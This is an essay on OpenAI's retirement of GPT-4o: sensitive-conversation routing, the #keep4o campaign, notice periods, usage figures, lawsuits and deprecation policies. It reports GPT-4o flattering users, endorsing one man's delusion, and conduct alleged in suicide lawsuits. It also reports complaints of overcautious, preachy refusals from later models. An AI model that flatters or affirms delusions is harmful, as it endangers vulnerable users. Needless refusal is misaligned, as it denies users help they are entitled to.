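The Raine family sued on 26 August, two weeks after GPT-4o had returned to all paying customers. OpenAI had made GPT-5 slightly warmer in the meantime, but on 2 September it announced that its router could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected" (quoted in Wu).

The safety case for switching models was that the reasoning version of GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests, so it was the better model to reply when a user seemed to be in distress. But switching also changed what subscribers were getting. Someone could pick GPT-4o, chat about a film, mention having felt worthless since a divorce, and get the next reply from another model in the same window, in a noticeably different tone.

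Complaints began in late September. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT might "switch mid-chat" to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation involved "sensitive and emotional topics". Many of GPT-4o's most devoted users wanted it for emotional topics, so although they could still select it, they could not rely on it being used in the conversations they cared about most.

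The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), published three days before the final retirement, gives the campaign's account of these months. The furious document calls the routing a "hijack" and claims that any personal language could trigger it, not only signs of danger. It attributes this claim to "independent technical analysis" without saying whose. It also gets some details wrong, saying that OpenAI notified developers on 28 November 2025 that chatgpt-4o-latest would be removed on 16 February, whereas OpenAI's own list gives 18 November and 17 February. Its dates are useful mainly where another source confirms them.

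Still, the complaint about oversensitive routing is plausible, because a detector for something rare produces mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate. OpenAI estimated that October that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking, which is 500 in a million. Suppose, as an invented example, that its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then switch models for 450 messages that needed it and 9,995 that didn't, so about 96% of the switches would be mistakes.

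OpenAI could reasonably accept that many false alarms, since a false alarm means a reply in an unfamiliar voice, while a missed case may mean a death. Most ChatGPT users would barely notice the false alarms, but people paying for GPT-4o to talk about their feelings would get them in exactly those conversations.

The campaign surveyed 604 people about the routing. Among those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 79% said it had made the model harder or impossible to use. The campaign also reports that disabled users often avoided ChatGPT during a crisis so as not to trigger the routing. Respondents came to the survey through the campaign, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general. But the safeguard was meant for people in crisis, so if even some of them stayed away because of it, it was failing them. OpenAI's two statements, as Wu quotes them, give no figures showing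 how often this happened.

### October 2025: "Code Orange"

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Turley sent all employees an urgent message declaring a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

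This is the best evidence that OpenAI thought its safety work hurt the business, but it is only a secondhand report of a message. "Safer" may be the reporters' word rather than Turley's. It is also unclear what data he had. People might have used GPT-5 less because it flattered them less, because its launch had gone badly, or because Google's models had improved, and a daily user count can't separate these causes.

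Some evidence from outside OpenAI suggested that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models that month. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition rather than just suggesting a crisis line. It was still poor at detecting harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab behind the earlier four-week trial also found a clear improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 did less well when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

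OpenAI also faced pressure to go further on safety. By then, The Times had uncovered nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalised and three died.

In mid-October Altman announced on X that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax its restrictions in most cases. Adults would get a more personable ChatGPT, and from December verified adults could have erotic conversations, which OpenAI had previously banned. "Mitigate" was a strong word given OpenAI's own figures, published two weeks later, which still showed signs of possible psychosis or mania in hundreds of thousands of users a week, though they don't show that ChatGPT caused them.

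In the same month, OpenAI updated GPT-5 so that it did far better on the company's tests for emotional reliance, and it added guidance against encouraging such reliance to the Model Spec, so this was not a simple swing from safety back to engagement. The company seems to have been betting that a chatbot could sound warmer in ordinary conversation while behaving more carefully in dangerous ones. The experiments in which training for warmth increased a model's mistakes suggest that this is difficult, though not that it is impossible.

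Altman got so many questions about GPT-4o on a livestream at the end of October that he remarked on the number. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* quotes him calling it "a model that some users really love" and one that had caused some users harm they didn't want. It also reports that he promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults. The campaign describes a slightly weaker commitment, in which Altman said OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o" and answered "Yes" when asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting.

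OpenAI said it had no plans to retire GPT-4o, and people deciding whether to renew a subscription could easily have taken that as a promise never to retire it. It wasn't one, and OpenAI announced the retirement about three months later.

### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. In its January 2026 announcement, the company wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" both models, with improvements to personality and more support for creative work. Users could choose a base style such as Friendly and separately turn the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm up or down. But the people most at risk from an agreeable chatbot may be the most likely to turn them up.

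Campaigners called GPT-5.1 colder than GPT-4o and complained of "Honeyed Suppression" in GPT-5.2, meaning that it refused or redirected them in a sympathetic tone. A Reddit user quoted by the Indian newspaper Mint described GPT-5.2 as patronising and constantly trying to de-escalate. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it cited the new models as a reason but acknowledged that it was still working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". The version of ChatGPT for adults that Altman had promised for December hadn't arrived either, although OpenAI had begun the necessary first step of predicting which users were under 18.

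### The second retirement

On 18 November 2025 OpenAI told developers that chatgpt-4o-latest would shut down in February. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that the date applied only to the API and that OpenAI had announced no schedule for ChatGPT. The campaign later called this a false assurance. It was accurate as worded, and it's unclear whether OpenAI already had a date in mind for ChatGPT. The two removals came four days apart, which suggests OpenAI planned them together, but it could have chosen the ChatGPT date later to fit the API date.

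On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. On the same day it would retire GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini, and the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o six months before. OpenAI said it was removing GPT-4o because the improvements its users had asked for were now in place and nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users, it wrote, were "still choosing GPT‑4o each day". It didn't mention sycophancy, emotional reliance or the lawsuits in the announcement.

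People inside OpenAI had worked on how to break the news respectfully, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Decoder. On a help page, OpenAI acknowledged that the change could be frustrating for someone the model had helped through "stressful moments". But the campaign lists an invitation, posted by an OpenAI employee the day after the announcement, to a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach on the day of the retirement. The campaign also alleges that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to describe the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial". I have found no independent confirmation of this.

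Some users had more at stake than a preferred tone. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April, and that getting rid of it was "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England who had a GPT-4o companion named Jayce, feared that the removal could itself lead to suicides. Many people in romantic relationships with their chatbots saw the retirement date, the day before Valentine's Day, as a cruel joke. But the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o.

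More than 20,000 people had signed petitions by the week of the removal, including one for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". The main petition on Change.org had almost 21,000 signatures just after the removal, according to TechRadar's *« On l'a perdu »*. The campaign demanded that OpenAI restore the model, publish it for anyone to run, and apologise. It threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike" if the company hadn't agreed by the end of 12 February.

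OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February. Business, enterprise and education customers lost access to GPT-4o in Custom GPTs on 3 April. Old conversations continued with newer models, and OpenAI has not restored GPT-4o since.

The campaign has linked the timing of the retirement to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren. On 28 January she asked OpenAI for financial information by 13 February, and the next day OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. There is no evidence that the letter caused the retirement. In November, ten weeks before the letter, OpenAI had already scheduled the API removal for mid-February, so the matching dates are less striking.

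### Was two weeks' notice enough?

In August, Altman had apologised for removing the old models suddenly and promised "plenty of notice" next time. The table shows how much notice OpenAI gave each time it withdrew a version of GPT-4o, based on its announcement for ChatGPT and its deprecations list for the API.

| What OpenAI withdrew | Announced | Last day | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
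| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| May 2024 version in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| August and November 2024 versions in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

ChatGPT's subscribers had fifteen days to prepare for losing GPT-4o. Developers had six times as long, though as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, they were losing the same model. Fifteen days is enough to rewrite some prompts or save old conversations, but it seems short for someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year, especially three months after Altman had said there were no plans to retire it.

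Advance notice removed the complaint about suddenness that OpenAI had conceded in August, which may have made it easier for the company to hold firm. But it doesn't seem to have calmed the people who cared most. The second protest was larger than the first under the campaign's hashtag, which suggests that suddenness wasn't their main grievance. The notice also gave campaigners two weeks to organise. It may have worked best for people who never posted about the retirement, such as a subscriber who could move a few GPT-4o prompts in an evening.

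### Were the newer models close enough?

OpenAI's claim that it had replaced what people liked about GPT-4o is plausible for casual users but doubtful for committed ones. No published blind comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 tests it. In Surge AI's comparison the previous summer, evaluators split almost evenly between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which suggests that many people would have been content with either even before the improvements. The campaign reports that newer models met the needs of 0% of its accessibility users, but these users had joined a campaign to keep GPT-4o, so a low figure is to be expected.

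OpenAI also retired GPT-4o's replacements within months. GPT-5.1, the first model it had tuned in response to GPT-4o's users, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o. In the API, OpenAI had recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the replacement for chatgpt-4o-latest, but shut it down on 23 July. Anyone who switched to it in February would have had to move again a little over five months later.

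This weakens any argument that a later model can replace an earlier one. Even if GPT-5.1 had closely resembled GPT-4o, its users would soon have been in the same position as GPT-4o's users. Newer models might have kept the resemblance, but OpenAI promised only more control over ChatGPT's manner, not that any particular manner would remain available.

### Safety and the lawsuits

To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal article, contains the most direct evidence of a reason OpenAI didn't give in public. People briefed on the decision said officials had explained in internal meetings that OpenAI was scrapping GPT-4o "in part" because it found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to push users to safer models.

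Later reports overstated the Journal's account. The Decoder says the problem "played a central role", and Sherwood News' *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* gives it as the reason for the decision. The Journal's wording is compatible with the reasons OpenAI published. The account comes from one newspaper citing unnamed people, though it fits what Altman said publicly in October about the harm.

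The Journal's sources talked about harm, but OpenAI's lawyers would also have had reasons to want GPT-4o gone, since each month it stayed available, someone else might be hurt and sue. They would also have had a reason to keep safety out of the announcement, because calling the model dangerous would have helped the families already in court. The seven suits of November 2025 came before the decision became public. The California order that brought the cases together can't have prompted the announcement, because it came later, on 3 February.

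OpenAI did not act as if GPT-4o were an urgent danger. It sold access to the model for nearly six months after the Raines sued, and it let business customers keep using it in Custom GPTs for seven weeks after other ChatGPT users lost access. It retired GPT-5, the safer model, on the same day as GPT-4o. It also kept older versions of GPT-4o in the API for most of another year.

OpenAI dropped chatgpt-4o-latest before the older API versions, but it seems to retire that kind of model quickly as a matter of course. It has since removed the equivalent API models for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 within months as well. The order of removal therefore may not show that OpenAI was less worried about the older versions, even though it was the 2025 version in ChatGPT that people had grown attached to.

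Safety concerns may explain why OpenAI refused to bring GPT-4o back better than they explain why it retired the model. OpenAI had discussed internally how hard the model's harms were to contain and was defending itself against lawsuits from bereaved families, so restoring the model by popular demand would have been very awkward. Restoring it had been much easier in August 2025, before the first of those suits.

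### How many people is 0.1%?

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% a day could describe very different numbers of people, because OpenAI didn't say which users it was counting. Reports often applied it to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, as Sherwood News did, which gives 800,000. But the percentage is for a day and the 800 million is for a week. The Journal said more carefully that the figure "could amount to hundreds of thousands".

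| If OpenAI meant 0.1% of | Assumed total | People choosing GPT-4o on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Daily users | 400 million | 400,000 |
| Paying subscribers | 40 million | 40,000 |

I made up the totals in the last two rows for illustration. A share of daily users is the most natural reading of "each day". The third reading is unlikely because OpenAI wrote "users", not "subscribers", but I can't rule it out from the announcement.

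A daily count also misses people who used GPT-4o only on some days. If 400,000 people chose it on an average day, and each did so three days a week, about 930,000 different people would have used it in a week. So 800,000 may be close to the weekly number, but only by coincidence, because the usual calculation doesn't measure weekly users.

Campaigners objected that the percentage was taken from a total that included hundreds of millions of free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. The arithmetic is sound. With 800 million users, 40 million of them paying, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the option. Their further claim that OpenAI "manufactured" the statistic doesn't follow. A small share of all users is relevant to a company deciding which models to run, provided readers know what it is a share of.

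The share was also small partly because of what OpenAI had done:

- **The paywall.** Since August 2025 only people paying at least $20 a month had been able to use GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and free users are the great majority.
- **The default.** New chats opened with a newer model. According to To Vima, subscribers had to select GPT-4o in a submenu for each new chat, and anyone who forgot or didn't bother counted as a user of something else.
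- **Routing.** Even after choosing GPT-4o, a subscriber might get replies from another model. If OpenAI counted the model that answered, this lowered the figure directly. If it counted the choice, it lowered the figure only by discouraging people.

Together, these factors could turn a substantial preference into a tiny percentage. Suppose that 2,000 of every 100,000 users would pick GPT-4o if ChatGPT offered every model equally. If 400 of them pay, 150 of those open the submenu on a given day, and 50 of those give up because a different model keeps answering their personal messages, 100 are left, or 0.1% of all users instead of 2%. These numbers are invented and others would give different results. The real preference may have been no higher than the figure OpenAI published.

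The 0.1% is therefore a fair estimate of how many people were devoted enough to pay, look for GPT-4o and put up with the routing, but a poor one of how many would have liked to have it.

The first of these numbers probably mattered more to OpenAI. In August 2025 it changed the default for everyone at once, on a day when the router failed, and also cut subscribers' limits and choice of models, so people with many different grievances complained together. In February 2026 the default stayed the same, and almost nobody using ChatGPT that week would have noticed a change. The remaining protest was intense but came from a much narrower group, and it asked for something OpenAI had a safety reason to refuse.

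### The campaign since February 2026

On 28 February, more than thirty campaigners held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with hundreds of paper cranes and printed messages about how GPT-4o had helped them, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). TechRadar's *OpenAI a tourné la page GPT-4o* reports that in May fans paid for a video on a screen in Times Square to mark the second anniversary of GPT-4o's release.

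The main petition had 23,930 signatures on 11 October 2026, only about 3,000 of them added in the eight months after the removal. It opened in April 2025, months before OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o, so its total isn't just a response to the February decision.

Since the retirement, campaigners have shifted from asking for GPT-4o back in ChatGPT to asking for its weights, which would let anyone with enough computing power run the model without OpenAI. A 2 February petition had asked for the weights under a licence for non-commercial research, but had drawn only 472 signatures by October. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked for the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that also allows commercial use. It argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action in its August 2024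 safety document. If OpenAI wouldn't publish the weights, the coalition wanted it at least to promise not to delete them.

On 7 October a long-standing campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt a general policy of publishing the weights of models it no longer develops. He did not ask for the training data, the training methods or OpenAI's internal tools. He also complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o too outdated to offer but too valuable to release.

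That last point is somewhat persuasive, but OpenAI could have reasons other than commercial ones. The risk ratings that the coalition cites don't cover the harm in the lawsuits, and they predate the March 2025 version by seven months. Publishing weights also can't be undone. OpenAI could end the April update's flattery within days because the model ran on the company's computers, but nobody could do the same for thousands of private copies. That permanence appeals to the campaigners, because no company could take the model away from them again.

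A promise not to delete the weights would not carry that risk. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It also let paying customers continue using Claude Opus 3 after retiring it in January 2026. 量子位 found no reply from OpenAI to any of the campaign's requests since the retirement.

OpenAI is closing the remaining ways to use GPT-4o. By 18 November 2026, the May 2024 version was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with it having shut down on 23 October as planned. The list gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the August and November 2024 versions. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement.

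OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, except for safety or compliance concerns. It allowed only 92 days here and gave no such reason in the list. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini got the same short notice, so the decision doesn't seem to be specific to GPT-4o. A developer complained on the OpenAI forum on 30 October that the shutdown came "without required notice", and nobody had replied by mid-November.

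## Did customers act as a check on OpenAI, and in which direction?

Customers acted as a check on OpenAI, but in both directions. Public complaints led it to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. In August, other complaints led it to restore GPT-4o, which probably flattered people more than its replacement did. In February 2026, OpenAI retired the model despite protests, and its figures showed that few people were using it.

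### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when a product gets worse, customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A company can tell from exit that something is wrong, but not what. Voice includes the reasons but takes more effort, and Hirschman expected less of it where leaving is easy. Loyal customers are slower to leave, so they may complain for longer first.

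One of his examples is a state school whose teaching gets worse. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who could best have explained what was wrong. Something similar may have happened to GPT-4o's ratings. A subscriber who disliked its manner could pick o3 from the menu or move to a rival chatbot, and would then stop giving GPT-4o thumbs-downs. Its ratings could rise without anyone changing their mind. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how large any such effect was.

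The measures OpenAI relied on are weak versions of Hirschman's two signals, voice and exit. A thumbs-down is a complaint without a reason. The rate at which people return each day indirectly measures how many leave, and like exit, it doesn't show why.

### Signals that disagreed

| When | Customer signal | What it favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, before release | Ratings and return visits in the A/B test | The flattering update | Released it |
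| April 2025, after release | Mockery and complaints in public | Less flattery | Withdrew the update within days |
| August 2025 | Complaints and threats to cancel | GPT-4o's return, more choice, higher limits | Restored GPT-4o for paying customers and raised the limits |
| October 2025 | Usage figures, as Turley described them | A warmer chatbot | Promised a more personable ChatGPT and later added warmth controls |
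| February 2026 | Petitions, posts and a threatened mass cancellation | Keeping GPT-4o | Retired it |
| February 2026 | Share of users choosing GPT-4o each day | Retirement | Retired it |

Customer preference therefore can't explain what OpenAI did, because there were usually customer signals on both sides. In April the company first relied on its private measurements, then gave way to public criticism. In February it relied on its private measurements and kept to its decision despite the protests.

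The threat of customers leaving was probably more serious in August than in February. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman outlines ChatGPT fixes amid subscription cancellation warnings* (2025) reports that when Altman announced changes on 12 August, he was addressing a broad group of paying subscribers who were unhappy about both the missing models and the colder tone. February's protesters were a narrower group but well organised. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes posts on one Reddit forum calling for street protests on 4 and 6 February and a "final wave" on 11 and 12 February. The site was also unsure whether OpenAI would give in again.

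By a rough calculation, their money mattered little to OpenAI. Suppose 400,000 people were choosing GPT-4o each day, one possible reading of OpenAI's 0.1%, and all of them cancelled a $20 monthly subscription. OpenAI would lose $96 million a year, about 0.7% of the $13 billion in revenue it expected for 2025. The real loss would be smaller, because some people would stay and because very heavy users cost more to serve than light ones.

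Free users, who had no subscription to cancel, got nothing back in August, so the reversal followed the money as well as the noise.

### Did people leave?

Some people certainly left, but no departure can be traced to GPT-4o from the available figures. Outside firms estimate app downloads and spending, and each of their measures is incomplete.

Quartz reported estimates from the analytics company Appfigures that people spent $1.35 billion in ChatGPT's mobile app between January and July 2025, or nearly $193 million a month. This is a useful baseline, but it ends just before GPT-5 came out. *Is Everyone on Vacation?* (Ariel, 2025) estimates that ChatGPT was the world's most downloaded app in August, with 48 million new downloads to TikTok's 38 million. But downloads don't measure cancellations, so this figure doesn't show how many subscribers left that month.

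Spending by existing customers is better evidence. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘flatlining’ subs in Europe*, reports a Deutsche Bank analysis of payments in the UK, Germany, France, Italy and Spain, which have about 15% of ChatGPT's users. The value of subscriptions there had been flat for the four months to mid-October 2025, after growing quickly since January 2023. The flat stretch began around mid-June, nearly two months before GPT-5 was released, so the loss of GPT-4o can't have started it, though it may have prolonged it. Many customers could also have cancelled in August without reducing total spending, if enough new subscribers replaced them.

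By early 2026 ChatGPT faced stronger competition. A week before GPT-4o's retirement, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had passed the previous quarter's 650 million monthly users, and estimated ChatGPT's monthly users at 810 million. The ChatGPT estimate is probably too low, since Altman had already claimed 800 million weekly users. Google credited its growth to a new model, and its image generator had also gone viral, but neither was related to GPT-4o.

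Two other campaigns make the February figures easy to misread. One, QuitGPT, began urging people early that month to cancel their subscriptions. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes it as a political and ethical protest unconnected with GPT-4o's retirement. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, the campaign started after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Donald Trump. Its organisers claimed more than 17,000 pledges, but nobody outside the campaign has checked that total, and it includes people who only intended to cancel. Some of those who pledged may also have been angry about GPT-4o.

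The other was a reaction to OpenAI's deal with the US Department of War. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775%. GPT-4o's supporters held their vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on the same day, which could be mistaken for the cause.

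Lee's comparison period, 28 January to 27 February, is more informative about GPT-4o because it includes both the announcement of the retirement and the retirement itself. Uninstalls rose by an average of 9% from one day to the next over those 30 days, while new US downloads rose by 2%. The uninstall average could hide a large one-day rise, since a doubling of uninstalls on 13 February would have added only about three points to it. But a firm tracking uninstalls would have been unlikely to miss a wave of departures as large as the one on 28 February.

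Even that wave did limited damage. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time on 2 March, but ChatGPT still had a mobile audience 60 times larger, and its worldwide daily users rose 3% that day. OpenAI's review of the quarter, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), describes consumer growth spreading across age groups and countries. The company has an interest in saying so, but outside estimates don't contradict it.

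Some customers cancel for more ordinary reasons. The Information suggested that businesses might drop paid chatbots because Google and Microsoft were including their own in office software the businesses already bought.

### Why so much voice and so little exit?

Hirschman's theory predicts loud protest from people who can't easily leave, and Lai applies it to the campaign's first week. Some obstacles to leaving were practical, since people had built their work and study around ChatGPT. Another was the belief that a companion existed only in GPT-4o, which meant there was nothing to move to another service. Earlier research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, found that some users tried to recreate their companion elsewhere, while others regarded it as dead. Lai found relatively few stories of switching among the posts and concludes that protest was the only response left.

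That is convincing for people like the user who wrote that "he's not Rui" without GPT-4o, but not for everyone. Lai quotes one person who posted, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." Members of companion forums discussed moving their companions to other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were building do-it-yourself versions of GPT-4o before the February retirement. This is a partial form of exit, because these users would leave the ChatGPT app while trying to keep what they liked about it.

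Lai's account of why the protesters stayed is also better supported than any claim about how many users felt trapped, because people who had switched had little reason to post under the hashtag.

### Did customers weaken a safety correction?

This is the most common reading of the case, and it is partly right about the effects. If GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, then bringing GPT-4o back exposed its users to more sycophancy, whatever OpenAI's reason for removing it. Those users had sought the model out and were probably more attached to it than the average customer. If the allegations in the Bowen Wan case are accurate, and the older version of ChatGPT she used was GPT-4o, then restoring the model in August, as customers had demanded, harmed at least one person.

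The reading is much weaker as an account of what OpenAI was doing. There is little evidence that the company removed GPT-4o for safety reasons, and hundreds of millions of free users stayed on GPT-5 even after the protest. The correction that OpenAI did eventually describe in terms of safety was the April rollback, which public complaint forced.

October fits this reading better than August does. Altman promised looser restrictions that month because people were using ChatGPT a little less than the company wanted, and no protest was needed. However, OpenAI also tightened its safeguards on emotional reliance.

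### Were customers defending a legitimate choice?

OpenAI removed eight models in a day without notifying paying customers. That was a bad way to treat them, whether or not GPT-4o was good for them, and Altman admitted as much about customers who relied on the models in their workflows. The remedies matched the complaint fairly well. OpenAI restored several models, promised notice of future removals, and, according to Platformer, said ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering.

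The larger protest in February suggests that notice and choice mostly satisfied the August protesters who had complained about procedure, but not those who were attached to GPT-4o itself and still wanted the model.

A right to notice is much narrower than a right to keep a product forever. A restaurant that drops a dish hasn't wronged its regulars, though it would be decent to warn someone who had booked a birthday dinner around it. The comparison fails where OpenAI had encouraged reliance, through memory and a warm manner, and someone had come to depend on the model in a crisis. Lai argues that a company that cultivates companion-like products takes on duties about how they end. That seems right, but a company can meet those duties and still retire the product.

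OpenAI's strongest offence against choice after August was arguably the rerouting of sensitive conversations, although it had a safety reason.

### Did protest change only the timing?

On this reading, OpenAI always meant to run fewer models because of cost and product design, and the protests only delayed GPT-4o's retirement by six months. Turley's remark in August that it had been a mistake not to offer the model "at least in the interim" supports this, as does OpenAI's habit of retiring GPT-4o's successors within months. Anthropic, which has no stake in defending OpenAI, says it retires its own models because the cost and complexity of keeping them public rise roughly in line with the number it serves.

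Cost doesn't dictate the result, however. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routers, told Goldman that routing lets companies keep using older models for questions they still answer well, so the money already spent on training them isn't wasted. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the software company Anyscale, told Goldman that a system of several models also lets a developer upgrade one part at a time. OpenAI could in principle have put GPT-4o behind the router, but it chose to build GPT-5 as a new family of models.

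Customers affected more than the timing of OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI credited feedback from GPT-4o's users with changes to its later models, and the version that drew complaints in April 2025 never came back. The view that customers affected only the timing works best as an account of GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal's reporting that OpenAI found the model's harms hard to contain adds a second reason for that removal, and either reason would have been enough for OpenAI to resist a small group of protesters.

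### The people no customer signal counts

All three readings describe a dispute between OpenAI and its customers. Bereaved families can reasonably object that this leaves out almost entirely the people most badly harmed. Users who have died can't tell the company why their subscriptions ended, and Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, may never have used the product.

People in the middle of a delusion can look like satisfied customers if satisfaction is measured by how often they return each day. Platformer describes a man who spent 300 hours talking with ChatGPT while it went along with his belief that he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat thought he seemed to be having a manic episode.

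If a model seriously harmed one in 100,000 of 800 million weekly users and all of them stopped using it, OpenAI would lose 8,000 users, or 0.001% of the weekly total. That drop would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation, and far smaller than the 5% increase in daily users that was the goal in OpenAI's October memo.

Lawsuits are the main way these families can influence OpenAI. They come late, but they include chat logs and can cost the company a great deal, so a few can outweigh many petitions. In April 2025, people who posted the model's absurd replies for fun also protected vulnerable users, without meaning to, by getting OpenAI to withdraw a version that could have hurt them.

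Campaigners for keeping GPT-4o complain that harm statistics also leave out people whom the model helped through a bad night and who coped worse without it. Both groups are hard to count, and nobody knows their relative size.

### Notice, legacy access and archived weights

Platformer proposed that AI companies give people at least several months to move from one model to another, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm, and keep old models online for even longer. The exception would need to be wider, since few people would have wanted the April update to stay up for several months while its fans switched models, even though its harms weren't catastrophic in the way a pandemic is. But the wider the exception, the more the company decides for itself when the promise applies.

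The table compares OpenAI's commitments with those of Anthropic, which has made more promises about retired models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stated minimum notice to developers | Six months for generally available models | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Latest example | 92 days for the last versions of GPT-4o | 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Notice to chat subscribers | "Plenty", in Altman's words; 15 days in practice | The 60-day rule covers developers' platforms |
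| Access after retirement | A limited transition period for enterprise and education customers | Claude Opus 3 for all paying users; no promise for other models |
| Weights | No known reply to campaigners who asked for a promise to keep them | Kept for at least the company's lifetime |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page sets its minimum notice period and records each past retirement. Developers had about six months' notice for Claude 3 Sonnet and for Claude Opus 3 in 2025. In all six announcements since December 2025, they have had 60 to 62 days, which is roughly the minimum. OpenAI broke its own six-month rule with GPT-4o but still gave developers more notice than Anthropic now does.

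Legacy access would do more for attached users. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* already lets organisations switch some older models back on while they adapt. Individual subscribers, who are more likely to have grown fond of a model, don't get that option. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the model stayed available to paying users after its retirement in January 2026, and to developers on request, partly because so many people loved it.

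Opus 3 was an easy model to keep available. Anthropic called it the company's most aligned model at the time of its release, and picked it for qualities such as honesty and emotional sensitivity. GPT-4o was the subject of lawsuits over suicides. Legacy access to a model like that gives the riskiest product to the people most attached to it, which is roughly what happened between August 2025 and February 2026. A company could offer such a model for a fixed period with closer monitoring, but GPT-4o's users resented the monitoring.

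Archiving the weights avoids this trade-off because the company doesn't have to keep serving the model. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes it as a small and low-cost first step that keeps open the possibility of bringing a model back. Its reasons include the loss to users who value a particular model, safety research, and the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them. Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers included a request for more guidance for users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic published a trial support page. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the pledge as going beyond anything he had seen from other companies and wanted some practical continued access next.

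An archive of GPT-4o's weights would matter mostly to researchers and courts, who may need to know what the 2025 version would have written. It would be little comfort to users who have lost a companion, because the weights would stay on OpenAI's computers.

Lai also suggests letting people carry parts of a relationship from one model to another. Lee notes that Claude had recently gained a feature for importing memories, which makes it easier to switch chatbots. In Hirschman's terms, this strengthens exit. A company that can lose its most devoted users more easily has more reason to listen to them, but also more reason to please them, so portability doesn't help with sycophancy.

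### Asking better questions

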